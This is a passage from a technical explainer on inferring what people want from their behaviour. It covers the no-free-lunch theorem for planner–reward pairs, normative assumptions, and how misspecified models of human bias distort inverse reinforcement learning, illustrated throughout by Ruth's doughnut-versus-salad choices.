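1. Any pair that fits Ruth's behaviour already contains her policy, because running p on R produces π. A program for the pair becomes a program for π with one short instruction added.
2. A program for π becomes any of the absurd pairs with a few more instructions. For the greedy pair, the reward function runs π and returns 1 if the action matches, and the planner is a loop that looks for the largest number.
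3. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest pair that fits, whatever that shortest pair is.

Another problem would remain even if a program could exclude these three. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before using it, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose Ruth eats fruit at home and doughnuts at the shop. She may want to eat less sugar, and succeed at home but fail at the shop. Or she may want as much sugar as possible, and succeed at the shop but fail at home. Both explanations predict the same behaviour and, written as programs, they differ by little more than two minus signs, so an AI assistant can't choose between them by picking the simpler one. Yet it would put fruit in her kitchen if it believed the first and doughnuts if it believed the second.

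Other measures of simplicity don't solve this. Counting only the complexity of the reward function favours the pair with zero reward, and counting only the planner's favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three absurd pairs, but it doesn't exclude a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising slow programs. The indifferent pair passes this test easily, because it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The other two pass if the planner can read the reward function's code.

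### What the theorem leaves open

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed amount to any program, but that amount can be enormous. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Ruth is the single symbol 0 and every other account takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their proofs to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as finding a maximum or reversing a sign. Ordinary programming languages can do this. But researchers have not settled on a definition of a reasonable language, and they could design one to favour the right account only if they already knew which account was right.

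They proved that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum length in such languages, and that reversing the signs adds little length. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the sensible pair, which matches human judgements about rationality, is much longer, and they give three arguments for this.

Human error is complicated. Irrelevant numbers tend to influence people's judgements, an effect called anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to specify the size of this effect in every situation and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs need no such detail, because in them the person is always right, always wrong or indifferent.

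Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements about rationality vary too much to follow from behaviour alone. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a study of a puzzle about risky choices, people disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

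These arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If Ruth's brain contains something like wants and a fallible way of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might compute her actions from those parts. The absurd pairs would then have to include that program, making them slightly longer than the sensible pair. Critics also argue that the same reasoning would defeat Occam's razor in physics, because a physicist could always write the history of the universe into its starting conditions. Armstrong replies that physicists are trying to predict events, whereas splitting a policy into wants and mistakes is a separate step that remains even when the predictions are perfect.

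The conjecture remains open, and a small difference in length could matter. In the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so if the sensible pair were 10 bits shorter than the next shortest pair, it would be about 1,000 times as probable. But switching to another reasonable programming language could easily change the lengths by more than 10 bits. The simplest pair might therefore be sensible in one language and absurd in another.

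### Why better prediction does not help

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without the theorem. In what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem far from solved, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

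Christiano argues that if an assistant only has to match an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But if it has to do better than the person, a perfectly accurate model only lets it copy them. With a complete table for Ruth, it could predict every doughnut she would choose and still not know whether to buy them for her. To improve on her choices, it needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can work out which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to throw out. This is why Christiano writes that "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair."

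The usual way to train a model is to reward accurate predictions. This can't teach a system which actions are mistakes, because it rewards predicting mistakes just as much as predicting good decisions. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't help either, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what Ruth wants help with. Christiano even thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question is badly defined than to answer it.

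Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks. People driving from one place to another act roughly rationally, and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. The results from Pittsburgh's taxi drivers fit this view. He doubts the method would extend to designing a city or running a company, where decisions have much wider consequences.

### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Most of Ruth's friends could probably tell whether she was enjoying her doughnuts or failing at a diet. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but the theorem applies to human observers too, so Ruth's friends must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone.

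Armstrong calls these normative assumptions. In *Normative assumptions*, a post on regret, he defines them as those that distinguish between planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy. No observation can confirm them, so he treats them as part of the definition of what a person wants.

His example is someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal probability, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. If we treat their words as just more behaviour, they could prefer either gift and simply like making those sounds. If we instead assume that expressions of regret reveal true reward, we can conclude that they prefer the sword, but not that they are rational. They could be trying to hide their love of swords and failing completely at lying.

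Further evidence can now help. If the person repeatedly tries to get the sword and then says they are glad to have it, the simplest explanation is that they want it and act sensibly. Simplicity is a useful guide here because the assumption about regret already establishes which gift they prefer.

That assumption isn't always true, though. People thank relatives for presents they dislike, and Ruth might say "I shouldn't have bought that" just to be polite to a friend who is on a diet. A rule that covers every such case would be long and complicated, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

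Asking people what they want has the same weakness, according to a companion post from 2017, also called *Normative assumptions*. People lie, leave things out and misjudge themselves. A program could use examples labelled by people to learn to discount false answers, but those labels can be wrong for the same reasons.

The companion post also shows how much a judgement of bias depends on what people consider relevant. If a shopper offers more for an item after hearing a high random number, nearly everyone would call this a bias. Offering more because the seller paid them a compliment, or less because of an insult, seems more reasonable. If the exchange will be broadcast, reacting to an insult can seem perfectly rational. The offer changes in all three cases, but people assume that shoppers care about dignity and reputation, and not about random numbers. These intuitions also vary between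 people and cultures.

### Looking inside the person

The theorem concerns only behaviour, so evidence about how someone reaches a decision might still separate wants from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely hand would beat, and Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. For this decision, the reward functions for those two motives are exact opposites.

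Suppose we could read the program that Alice is running. It might call because it estimates from the cards that she will probably win, or because it estimates from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose. The action is the same in both cases, but we could tell from the program which outcome she wants.

This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might measure something else, and the parts of a human brain have no names at all. To read Alice's wants from her neurons, an observer would need to know which activity represents winning. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as the old problem of symbol grounding: how symbols inside a system come to refer to things outside it.

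Brain scans leave the same question open. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) warns that strong activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in valuing options, is not a direct measure of how well off someone is, because the signal depends on context. Ruth's striatum could respond strongly at the doughnut counter because she loves doughnuts or because she is struggling to resist them. The paper also describes a standard some economists use, based on the preferences people would endorse under better conditions, free of errors and failures of self-control. This standard would suit Ruth's assistant well, but someone has to decide which conditions are better, and that is another normative assumption. Bodily signs of regret or distress need similar interpretation.

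### Armstrong's later proposals

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argued that the theorem is a real problem but not a reason to give up. In his optimistic scenario, people label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias". A program learns rough categories of preference, belief and bias from these labels, then uses the categories to interpret what people have written about their own minds in psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels. That writing then serves as evidence for improving the categories.

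In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. The program reads a psychology paper and learns only that a person wrote those words. Its categories fit the labelled examples but fail elsewhere, and adding more labels only pushes the errors slightly further from those examples. Armstrong thinks anchoring, for example, is formally closer to a taste than to many other biases. Greater intelligence wouldn't fix this, because the categories themselves would be poorly defined.

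Armstrong had already set out a research agenda that starts with what happens in people's minds. The Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, described it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning that AI mostly carries out, using the right assumptions supplied by people. The agenda's basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison a person makes in their own mental model between situations that differ in one respect. For example, Ruth might compare an evening with a doughnut to the same evening without one, or imagine being healthier.

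The agenda combines partial preferences as follows:

1. Identify the comparisons a person makes, or would make if someone asked them a short question that didn't steer the answer.
2. Give each comparison a weight according to how strongly the person holds it.
3. Group similar comparisons and extend them to new situations.
4. Adjust the weights using the person's preferences about their own preferences. If Ruth wishes she didn't crave sugar, the craving counts for less.
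5. Add everything up into a single utility function.

Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as a person's real preferences is a normative assumption, and he describes the result as constructed rather than discovered. This makes the choices explicit, but nobody can yet read such comparisons from a brain, and different ways of weighting them could produce different results. Ruth might also reject the preferences assigned to her, because people tend to object when a machine tells them what they really want.

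Recent work also questions whether one set of numbers can represent what people want. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that behaviour rarely shows whether someone values two options equally, is unsure, or has no common measure for comparing them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having flu. A utility function can give both outcomes high numbers, but it can't record that she wants the vaccination in order to avoid flu. Ruth's assistant needs this kind of information. If Ruth buys a doughnut only because she is hungry, soup would do just as well.

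*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats rationality as a social norm that people learn. It argues that this is simpler than assuming both a built-in drive to maximise utility and a utility function for every context. As a theory of behaviour, it is close to the indifferent planner, whose actions don't depend on any reward. The theory could predict Ruth's purchases without showing which habits she would want help breaking.

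### What an assumption about the planner makes possible

Without an assumption about the planner, every reward function remains possible, but an observer who assumes a particular planner can learn far more. If the observer assumes the Boltzmann model and knows both the environment and the discount on later rewards, the only ambiguity left is potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues.

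The observer can also treat the reward as known and infer something else, such as the person's beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether behaviour can determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting together, and explains how economists make the problem solvable by adding assumptions. For example, they can assume that a player who is serving gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. If they also restrict the form of the player's beliefs, they can infer those beliefs from the player's choices. The same approach could reveal Ruth's false belief about the grocer's closing time, but only if the assistant already knew what she wanted for dinner.

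*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still working out what is good for them. It first assumes only that the person is a no-regret learner, which means that their average loss compared with the best fixed way of acting shrinks towards zero over time. In general, watching such a person reveals only which action they prefer in each situation. If Ruth gradually settles on the sandwich bar, the assistant learns that she likes sandwiches best, but not whether she would like a doughnut almost as much or far less. It would need to know this if the sandwich bar closed.

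With stronger assumptions, such as Boltzmann rationality, the paper can set a bound on how far the inferred reward function is from the true one. The bound depends on how often the person visited each situation. Choices of less valuable options then provide information, because people make them at rates that reflect the options' value. But the paper notes that the Boltzmann model poorly describes people with limited reasoning ability. To follow it exactly, Ruth would have to know the value of every option perfectly and then choose among them partly at random.

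## How a wrong model of the person distorts the result

No real person follows the Boltzmann model exactly. Researchers use the term misspecification for a mismatch between the assumed model of a person and how that person decides. The harm depends largely on whether the person's departures from the model are random or systematic. Random errors average out, but an assistant that ignores a systematic bias becomes more confident in a wrong answer the longer it observes the person.

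### Three doughnuts with temptation

Ruth's assistant was comparing θ₁, under which she likes doughnuts, with θ₂, under which she prefers salad. With β = 1, it predicted that she would buy a doughnut on 88% of evenings under θ₁ and on 27% under θ₂. After she bought a doughnut on three evenings, the probability it assigned to θ₁ rose from 0.5 to 0.97.

Suppose Ruth prefers salad and follows this model, so her doughnuts are random slips. There is a 2% chance that she slips on each of the first three evenings, and those slips would leave the assistant badly wrong. But if she then buys salad on seven of the next ten evenings, roughly as the model predicts, the probability of θ₁ falls to 0.004.

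Suppose Ruth prefers salad but gives in to temptation on 80% of the evenings when she passes the shop. A better model would give a doughnut a probability of 0.8 under θ₂ and perhaps 0.9 under θ₁, since even a doughnut-lover sometimes buys something else. Each doughnut then multiplies the odds of θ₁ by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, instead of 3.3. Three doughnuts multiply the odds by 1.42, which gives θ₁ a probability of only 0.59. The table shows what happens as the record gets longer and Ruth keeps giving in at the same rate.

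| Evenings | Doughnuts | Salads | Probability of θ₁ if the model has only noise | Probability of θ₁ if the model has temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.01 |

Bayes' rule favours the candidate whose predictions come closest to what happened. Ruth buys doughnuts on 80% of evenings, which is much closer to 88% than to 27%. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a general version of this. When the truth is not among the candidates, the posterior gathers around the nearest candidate, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

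D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the true probability of each outcome and q is the probability the candidate assigns to it. For Ruth, the divergence is 0.03 for θ₁ and 0.61 for θ₂. Each evening, the log odds for θ₁ grow on average by the difference between these two values, even though neither candidate describes her correctly.

When an assistant's model of the person is wrong, its stated confidence is a poor guide to how often it would be right. According to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), if the model is wrong, a range that should contain the truth 95% of the time can contain it at a rate arbitrarily far from 95%.

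Even with the better model, the assistant needs about a hundred evenings to reach the right answer, because a doughnut-lover and a tempted salad-lover act almost alike at the shop. It would learn faster from seeing her take a detour. Suppose that after the third doughnut a second way home opens, which takes five minutes longer and avoids the shop. A doughnut-lover has no reason to take it and might do so on 2% of evenings, while someone who prefers salad and knows she is easily tempted might take it on 40%. Seeing one detour then divides the odds of θ₁ by 20, which lowers its probability from 0.59 to 0.07.

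If Ruth keeps walking past the shop, the assistant learns much less, because she may not foresee the temptation. An assistant that models her errors only as noise also misses most of the evidence in a detour, because it has to treat the detour as a mistake under both reward functions. If the longer walk is worth 0 to Ruth, the probability of θ₁ falls only from 0.97 to 0.94.

In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, the machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans ran a similar calculation for procrastination. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and waits until the last day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days, a program that assumed rational choice plus random noise assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finished it on the ninth day, the program attributed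 all of their behaviour to noise, and its estimate of how much they cared returned to roughly its starting value. A program that also allowed for a bias towards the present never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

### Treating bias as noise

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people to measure this kind of damage across many biases. They didn't use real volunteers because experimenters can't give someone a single bias, since people have a mixture of them, and can't check an inferred reward function against the person's true one. Nobody knows what the true one is, and the person's own report of it may be biased too.

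They started from the Bellman equation, which describes how a rational planner values each state:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The value of a state is the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible outcomes. Chan and colleagues created eight kinds of biased planner by changing one part of this calculation at a time.

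| Part changed | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control | Treats the likeliest outcome as more certain than it is |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Responds less than proportionally to large gains and losses, and weighs losses differently from gains |
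| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | Cares about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Discount γ | Myopic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Number of steps considered | Myopic planning | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Form of the discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts steeply over the near future and gently after that |

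Each bias had a setting for its strength. The first tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 candidate reward functions. An observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and applied Bayes' rule exactly.

The measure of success was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. An observer that is certain of the true reward function scores 0, and one that gives all 64 candidates equal probability scores 4.16.

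When the observer treated a biased person as merely noisy, the loss rose sharply. Whether the observer used a correct model or a noisy-rational one affected the loss far more than which bias the person had. In some cases, the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. Ruth's assistant, for example, gives the truth a probability of 0.5 before it sees any purchases, for a loss of 0.69. After ten evenings with the noise-only model, that probability falls to 0.003 and the loss rises to 5.9.

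Chan and colleagues also describe a small grid with two rewards, one near the person and one further away. A person who plans at most four steps ahead can't take the distant reward into account, so they go for the near one. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the near reward can't be much smaller than the distant one, although the person never compared them.

An observer with a rough model of the bias often did much better than one that assumed noise, even when the model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or confused the two kinds of myopia in the table.

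This tolerance has limits, as Ruth's case shows. When tempted, she actually gives in 80% of the time. If the assistant thinks the figure is 70%, then after a hundred evenings it correctly lowers the probability of θ₁, to 0.13. If it thinks the figure is 60%, the same evenings lead it to raise that probability to 0.99, because her behaviour is closer to what it expects of a doughnut-lover than of a tempted Ruth.

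### When a bias reveals more than rational choice

Chan and colleagues found that an observer could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one if it knew the bias exactly and had enough data. This was true for at least one strength of every type of bias they tested except prospect bias. They had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from. With 30 steps of behaviour, a strong optimist was the most informative.

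A rational person may act the same way under different reward functions. The researchers showed this on a five-by-five grid of ice with holes in it. A rational person always took a detour around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, whether the smaller one was worth 1 or 0. A person who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward if it was worth 1, so their choice revealed its value.

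A repeat of the test used a simulated driver who wanted to merge between two slower cars while maintaining speed. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

A guess among four equally likely candidates has a log loss of 1.386, so the observer learnt almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. That driver merged in much the same way however much weight it gave to speed. The driver who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake the car in front, but only when it gave speed enough weight. The observer's log loss for that driver was 0.690, about what it would get by narrowing four candidates to two.

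Another inference method, which returns a single best estimate, showed the same pattern. The match between inferred and true weights (1 is perfect) was 0.999 for the driver planning three steps ahead and 0.350 for the one planning seven. Chan and colleagues started this method's search from the true weights, so the matches would probably be worse from other starting points.

They also proved that the advantage can be as large as possible. Suppose one option is worth 1, 2, 3 or more, and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the valuable option, so their choices don't show how valuable it is. How often a Boltzmann person takes it depends on its exact value. But the proof assumes that the observer knows this frequency perfectly. With β = 1, the person takes an option worth 5 about 99.3% of the time and one worth 6 about 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart would take a very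 long record of choices.

Ruth's temptation has the opposite effect. A rational Ruth would reveal her preference at once by buying the salad, but temptation makes her act almost like someone who prefers doughnuts. A known bias therefore helps only if it makes people with different preferences behave more differently. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but did not test this with real people. In their driving task, the observer knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned, but it wouldn't know this about a stranger.

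### How much error the inference can tolerate

The biases in these simulations were often large. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that whether a nearly correct model of the person gives a nearly correct reward function depends on the kind of error that remains.

Their negative result applies when actions vary continuously. For any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by as little as they like and whose most likely actions are exactly those observed. Yet when the assumed model is used to infer that person's reward, the squared error is more than half the largest possible.

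Hong and colleagues give the example of a person picking a number between 0 and 1. The person likes low numbers but wildly overestimates the value of a tiny range around 1. This range is so narrow that the bias hardly affects the person's overall behaviour. But the only choice the observer sees is the number 1, which the bias caused, so the observer wrongly infers that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that are observed.

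Their positive result is a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's assumed policy is from their real one, averaged over the situations the person meets. If it shrinks, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. Roughly, the condition means that if a person prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla.

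Even simple problems can violate this seemingly harmless assumption. In a three-by-three grid, Hong and colleagues found a case where going up is the best action when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The limit can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues calculate a limit on how far a person's false beliefs about the effects of actions can move the real policy from the assumed one. In their test grids, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98, the formula multiplies the error in those beliefs by 75,000, so it would allow an enormous divergence even for a slight misunderstanding.

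Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. In the grids, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or gave too little weight to later rewards, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the observer's model diverged from their behavior. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the observer had to infer where the pad was.

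Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten, treated that policy as the true person, and gave the observer a series of models that came closer and closer to it. The observer's errors got smaller as its model improved.

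This test used real human mistakes and had a known right answer, a rare combination. But the observer had to infer only one number, and a model that imitates ten players combined may act more regularly than any one of them. Each simulated or imitated player also had a fixed policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that earlier corrections for human error generally assume a fixed policy, although people who are still learning change how they act.

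### Which errors the standard models survive

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mismatches do no harm if the observer has unlimited data. They counted a mismatch as harmless if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

The assumption of perfect rationality is reliable only when it matches the person's behavior exactly. The Boltzmann model tolerates some mismatch, and correctly identifies the best policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. Ruth breaks this condition when she gives in on 80% of evenings. If she gave in on 40%, the assistant would still conclude that she prefers salad.

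The observer can get the whole ranking right only if the person follows the Boltzmann model, though the observer can be wrong about β, which sets the amount of noise in the person's choices. Maximum causal entropy, the version that accounts for the person's own later randomness, also preserves the ranking only if the observer is wrong about nothing except the amount of noise.

A wrong β is harmless here if it only rescales the inferred rewards, which requires the rescaled rewards to be among the assistant's candidates. An assistant that assumes too high a β will then infer that a very erratic doughnut-lover likes doughnuts slightly. But suppose the assistant assumes β = 1 and considers only θ₁ and θ₂. If Ruth follows θ₁ with β = 0.1, she buys doughnuts on 55% of evenings, and the assistant will wrongly settle on θ₂.

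None of the standard models is robust to errors about how much the person discounts later rewards or about how actions lead to outcomes. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee similar policies, contrary to what they had supposed in 2023.

The distance between two reward functions can be measured on a scale where 0 means they rank policies the same way, 1 means they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. If the model of the person has any error in the discount factor, however small, no general guarantee can put the inferred reward function closer than 0.5 to the true one.

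The cause is potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing behaviour. Suppose Ruth discounts each later step by 0.90, and stopping at the shop on the way home is worth 0.5 more to her than going straight home. If we add 90 to the reward for entering the shop and subtract 100 from the reward for the next step, her choice stays the same, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0. An observer can't tell from her behaviour which of the two reward functions she has.

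For an assistant that discounts by 0.91, the change is worth 90 − 0.91 × 100 = −1, which turns an advantage of about 0.5 into a disadvantage of about 0.5. The assistant should therefore take Ruth to the shop under one reward function and straight home under the other.

A wrong belief about the outcomes of actions causes similar problems. A person on a slippery floor who tries to step right might be equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these movements. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average reward of 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first rewards moving right and the second penalises it.

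Skalse and Abate also showed that small changes in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference, because someone who barely likes an option behaves almost exactly like someone who barely dislikes it. Excluding reward functions with small values doesn't solve the problem, because reward shaping can make the values large without affecting any choice.

These findings seem to contradict those of Hong and colleagues because the two papers measure different things. Hong and colleagues compare the reward numbers directly and assume that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing what the person wants. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but lead to opposite actions. Skalse and Abate also point out that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well.

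Skalse and Abate's results cover the worst case among all possible reward functions, including strange ones like the pair of 90 and −100. They acknowledge that an observer that could rule out the strange ones might get a much better guarantee. The observer would need good reason to believe that the true reward function was not among those it excluded.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the errors that more data can remove from those that remain. Their program chooses the environments in which it watches an expert, and it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. They then considered an expert who is slightly mistaken about the aim of the task and therefore acts well for a reward function close to the true one. The loss from using the inferred reward has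 roughly this limit:

loss ≤ error from limited data + loss from the expert's own mistake

More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second, no matter how well the program chooses what to watch. The result covers only small mistakes, so it may not apply to a temptation as strong as Ruth's.

### Mistakes about the person's situation

An observer can also go wrong by misunderstanding what the person knew or could do at the time. Steinhardt and Evans discuss several such errors, which can occur even if the person is perfectly rational.

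**Missing actions.** An observer that wrongly believes an action was available may conclude that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. Suppose the corner shop sells out of salad before Ruth arrives. The assistant still counts each doughnut she chooses as a rejection of salad, and after three it gives θ₁ a probability of 0.97. If it correctly modelled her choice as one between a doughnut and nothing, both worth 0 to her under θ₂, the probability would be 0.85. Skalse and Abate cite a finding by Freedman, Shah and Dragan that mistakes about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inference.

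An observer also has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. Software that labels the reflex as an ordinary action treats it as evidence of what he values, even though it may not be.

An observer can misjudge what a person wants if it is wrong about what they know or remember. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk, when they wanted a drink. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. These explanations imply different preferences. And if a person keeps resetting a password, an observer that doesn't account for forgetting may conclude that they want to reset passwords.

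Much of the data companies have consists of short records of many people. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to election polls that question different voters each time. A two-point rise in a candidate's support could mean that 2% of voters switched to the candidate, or that 6% switched to the candidate and 4% switched away. Similarly, a company that sees a thousand shoppers once each can't tell which of them are trying to change a habit.

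Long records of one person may also leave out what matters. A website may record a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed. Someone might also do boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that assumes they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A program with the right goal in its model could be right every day, but it would score worse if it made a few small errors about how the work leads to the goal. Choosing the program that predicts better would then mean choosing the one that is wrong about the person's motive.

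The details of people's behaviour might still reveal what they want, since people who study for an exam choose different material from people who study for fun. Steinhardt and Evans accept this as reasonable but point to a warning from the history of language modelling. Researchers expected models based on grammatical structure to predict text better than models that used only the preceding words, but the simpler models predicted it better.

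### Symptoms and likely causes

These errors leave signs in the results, although most signs have more than one possible cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence keeps rising while predicted frequencies stay wrong | A systematic bias that the model leaves out | The assistant predicts doughnuts on 88% of evenings, and Ruth buys them on 80% |
| The estimated β is unusually low | A missing goal, or a bias that the model treats as noise | Ruth buys doughnuts only on the days her neighbour visits |
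| Preferences reverse as an option gets closer | Too much weight on immediate reward | Ruth plans on salad at noon and buys a doughnut at six |
| The person makes an effort to avoid something they usually choose | A temptation they foresee | Ruth takes the longer way home |
| The person goes to some trouble for no visible benefit | A false belief or missing information | Ruth walks to a grocer that has closed |
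| The person seems to dislike an option they never take | The option was not available | The shop sells out of salad before Ruth arrives |
| The person seems to enjoy tedious work | The record ends before the result | The assistant sees Ruth studying but not her exam |
| The inferred reward works in familiar settings and fails in new ones | A wrong discount, a wrong belief about outcomes, or potential shaping | The assistant still expects Ruth to turn left after the roadworks |
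| Early and late records imply different rewards | The person is still learning, or their wants have changed | Ruth tries doughnuts for a month and then settles on sandwiches |

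## Building known biases into the model

If Ruth plans at noon to eat salad but buys a doughnut at six, an observer who suspects temptation can include it in the model of how she decides and infer its strength together with her preferences. Bayes' rule works as before, but each hypothesis now describes a person's wants, beliefs and failings, and becomes more probable if such a person would have acted as Ruth did.

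### Why a plan made at noon fails at six

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for temptation and false belief in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their model uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only part of its full value:

share of full value = 1 / (1 + kd)

The number k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and steps of one day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 they change their mind and take the $100. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, never produces this reversal.

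Suppose the doughnut shop is ten minutes from Ruth's station and her home is fifteen, and each step is five minutes. A doughnut is worth 6 to her, the salad at home is worth 11, and k is 1.

| Where Ruth is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the salad |
|---|---|---|
| At the station | 6 / 3 = 2 | 11 / 4 = 2.75 |
| At the shop | 6 / 1 = 6 | 11 / 2 = 5.5 |

Ruth leaves the station meaning to eat salad, but if she walks past the doughnut shop, she will buy a doughnut. A naive agent assumes that it will go on valuing things as it does now, while a sophisticated agent predicts its own change of mind. If Ruth is sophisticated, she knows that walking past the shop will get her the doughnut, worth 2 from where she stands. The longer way home takes one more step and gets her the salad, worth 11 / 5 = 2.2, so she takes it. If she is naive, she expects to get the salad by the short way, worth 2.75,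 and sees no reason for a detour.

The two types differ in one term of the model. The value of taking action a in state s, seen from d steps earlier, is

EU_d(s, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU_{d+1}(s′, a′)]

Here U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The naive agent predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as though it will still treat the choice as a future one when it reaches s′. The sophisticated agent predicts a′ using a delay of 0, the delay it will actually use there. Both then choose with Boltzmann noise.

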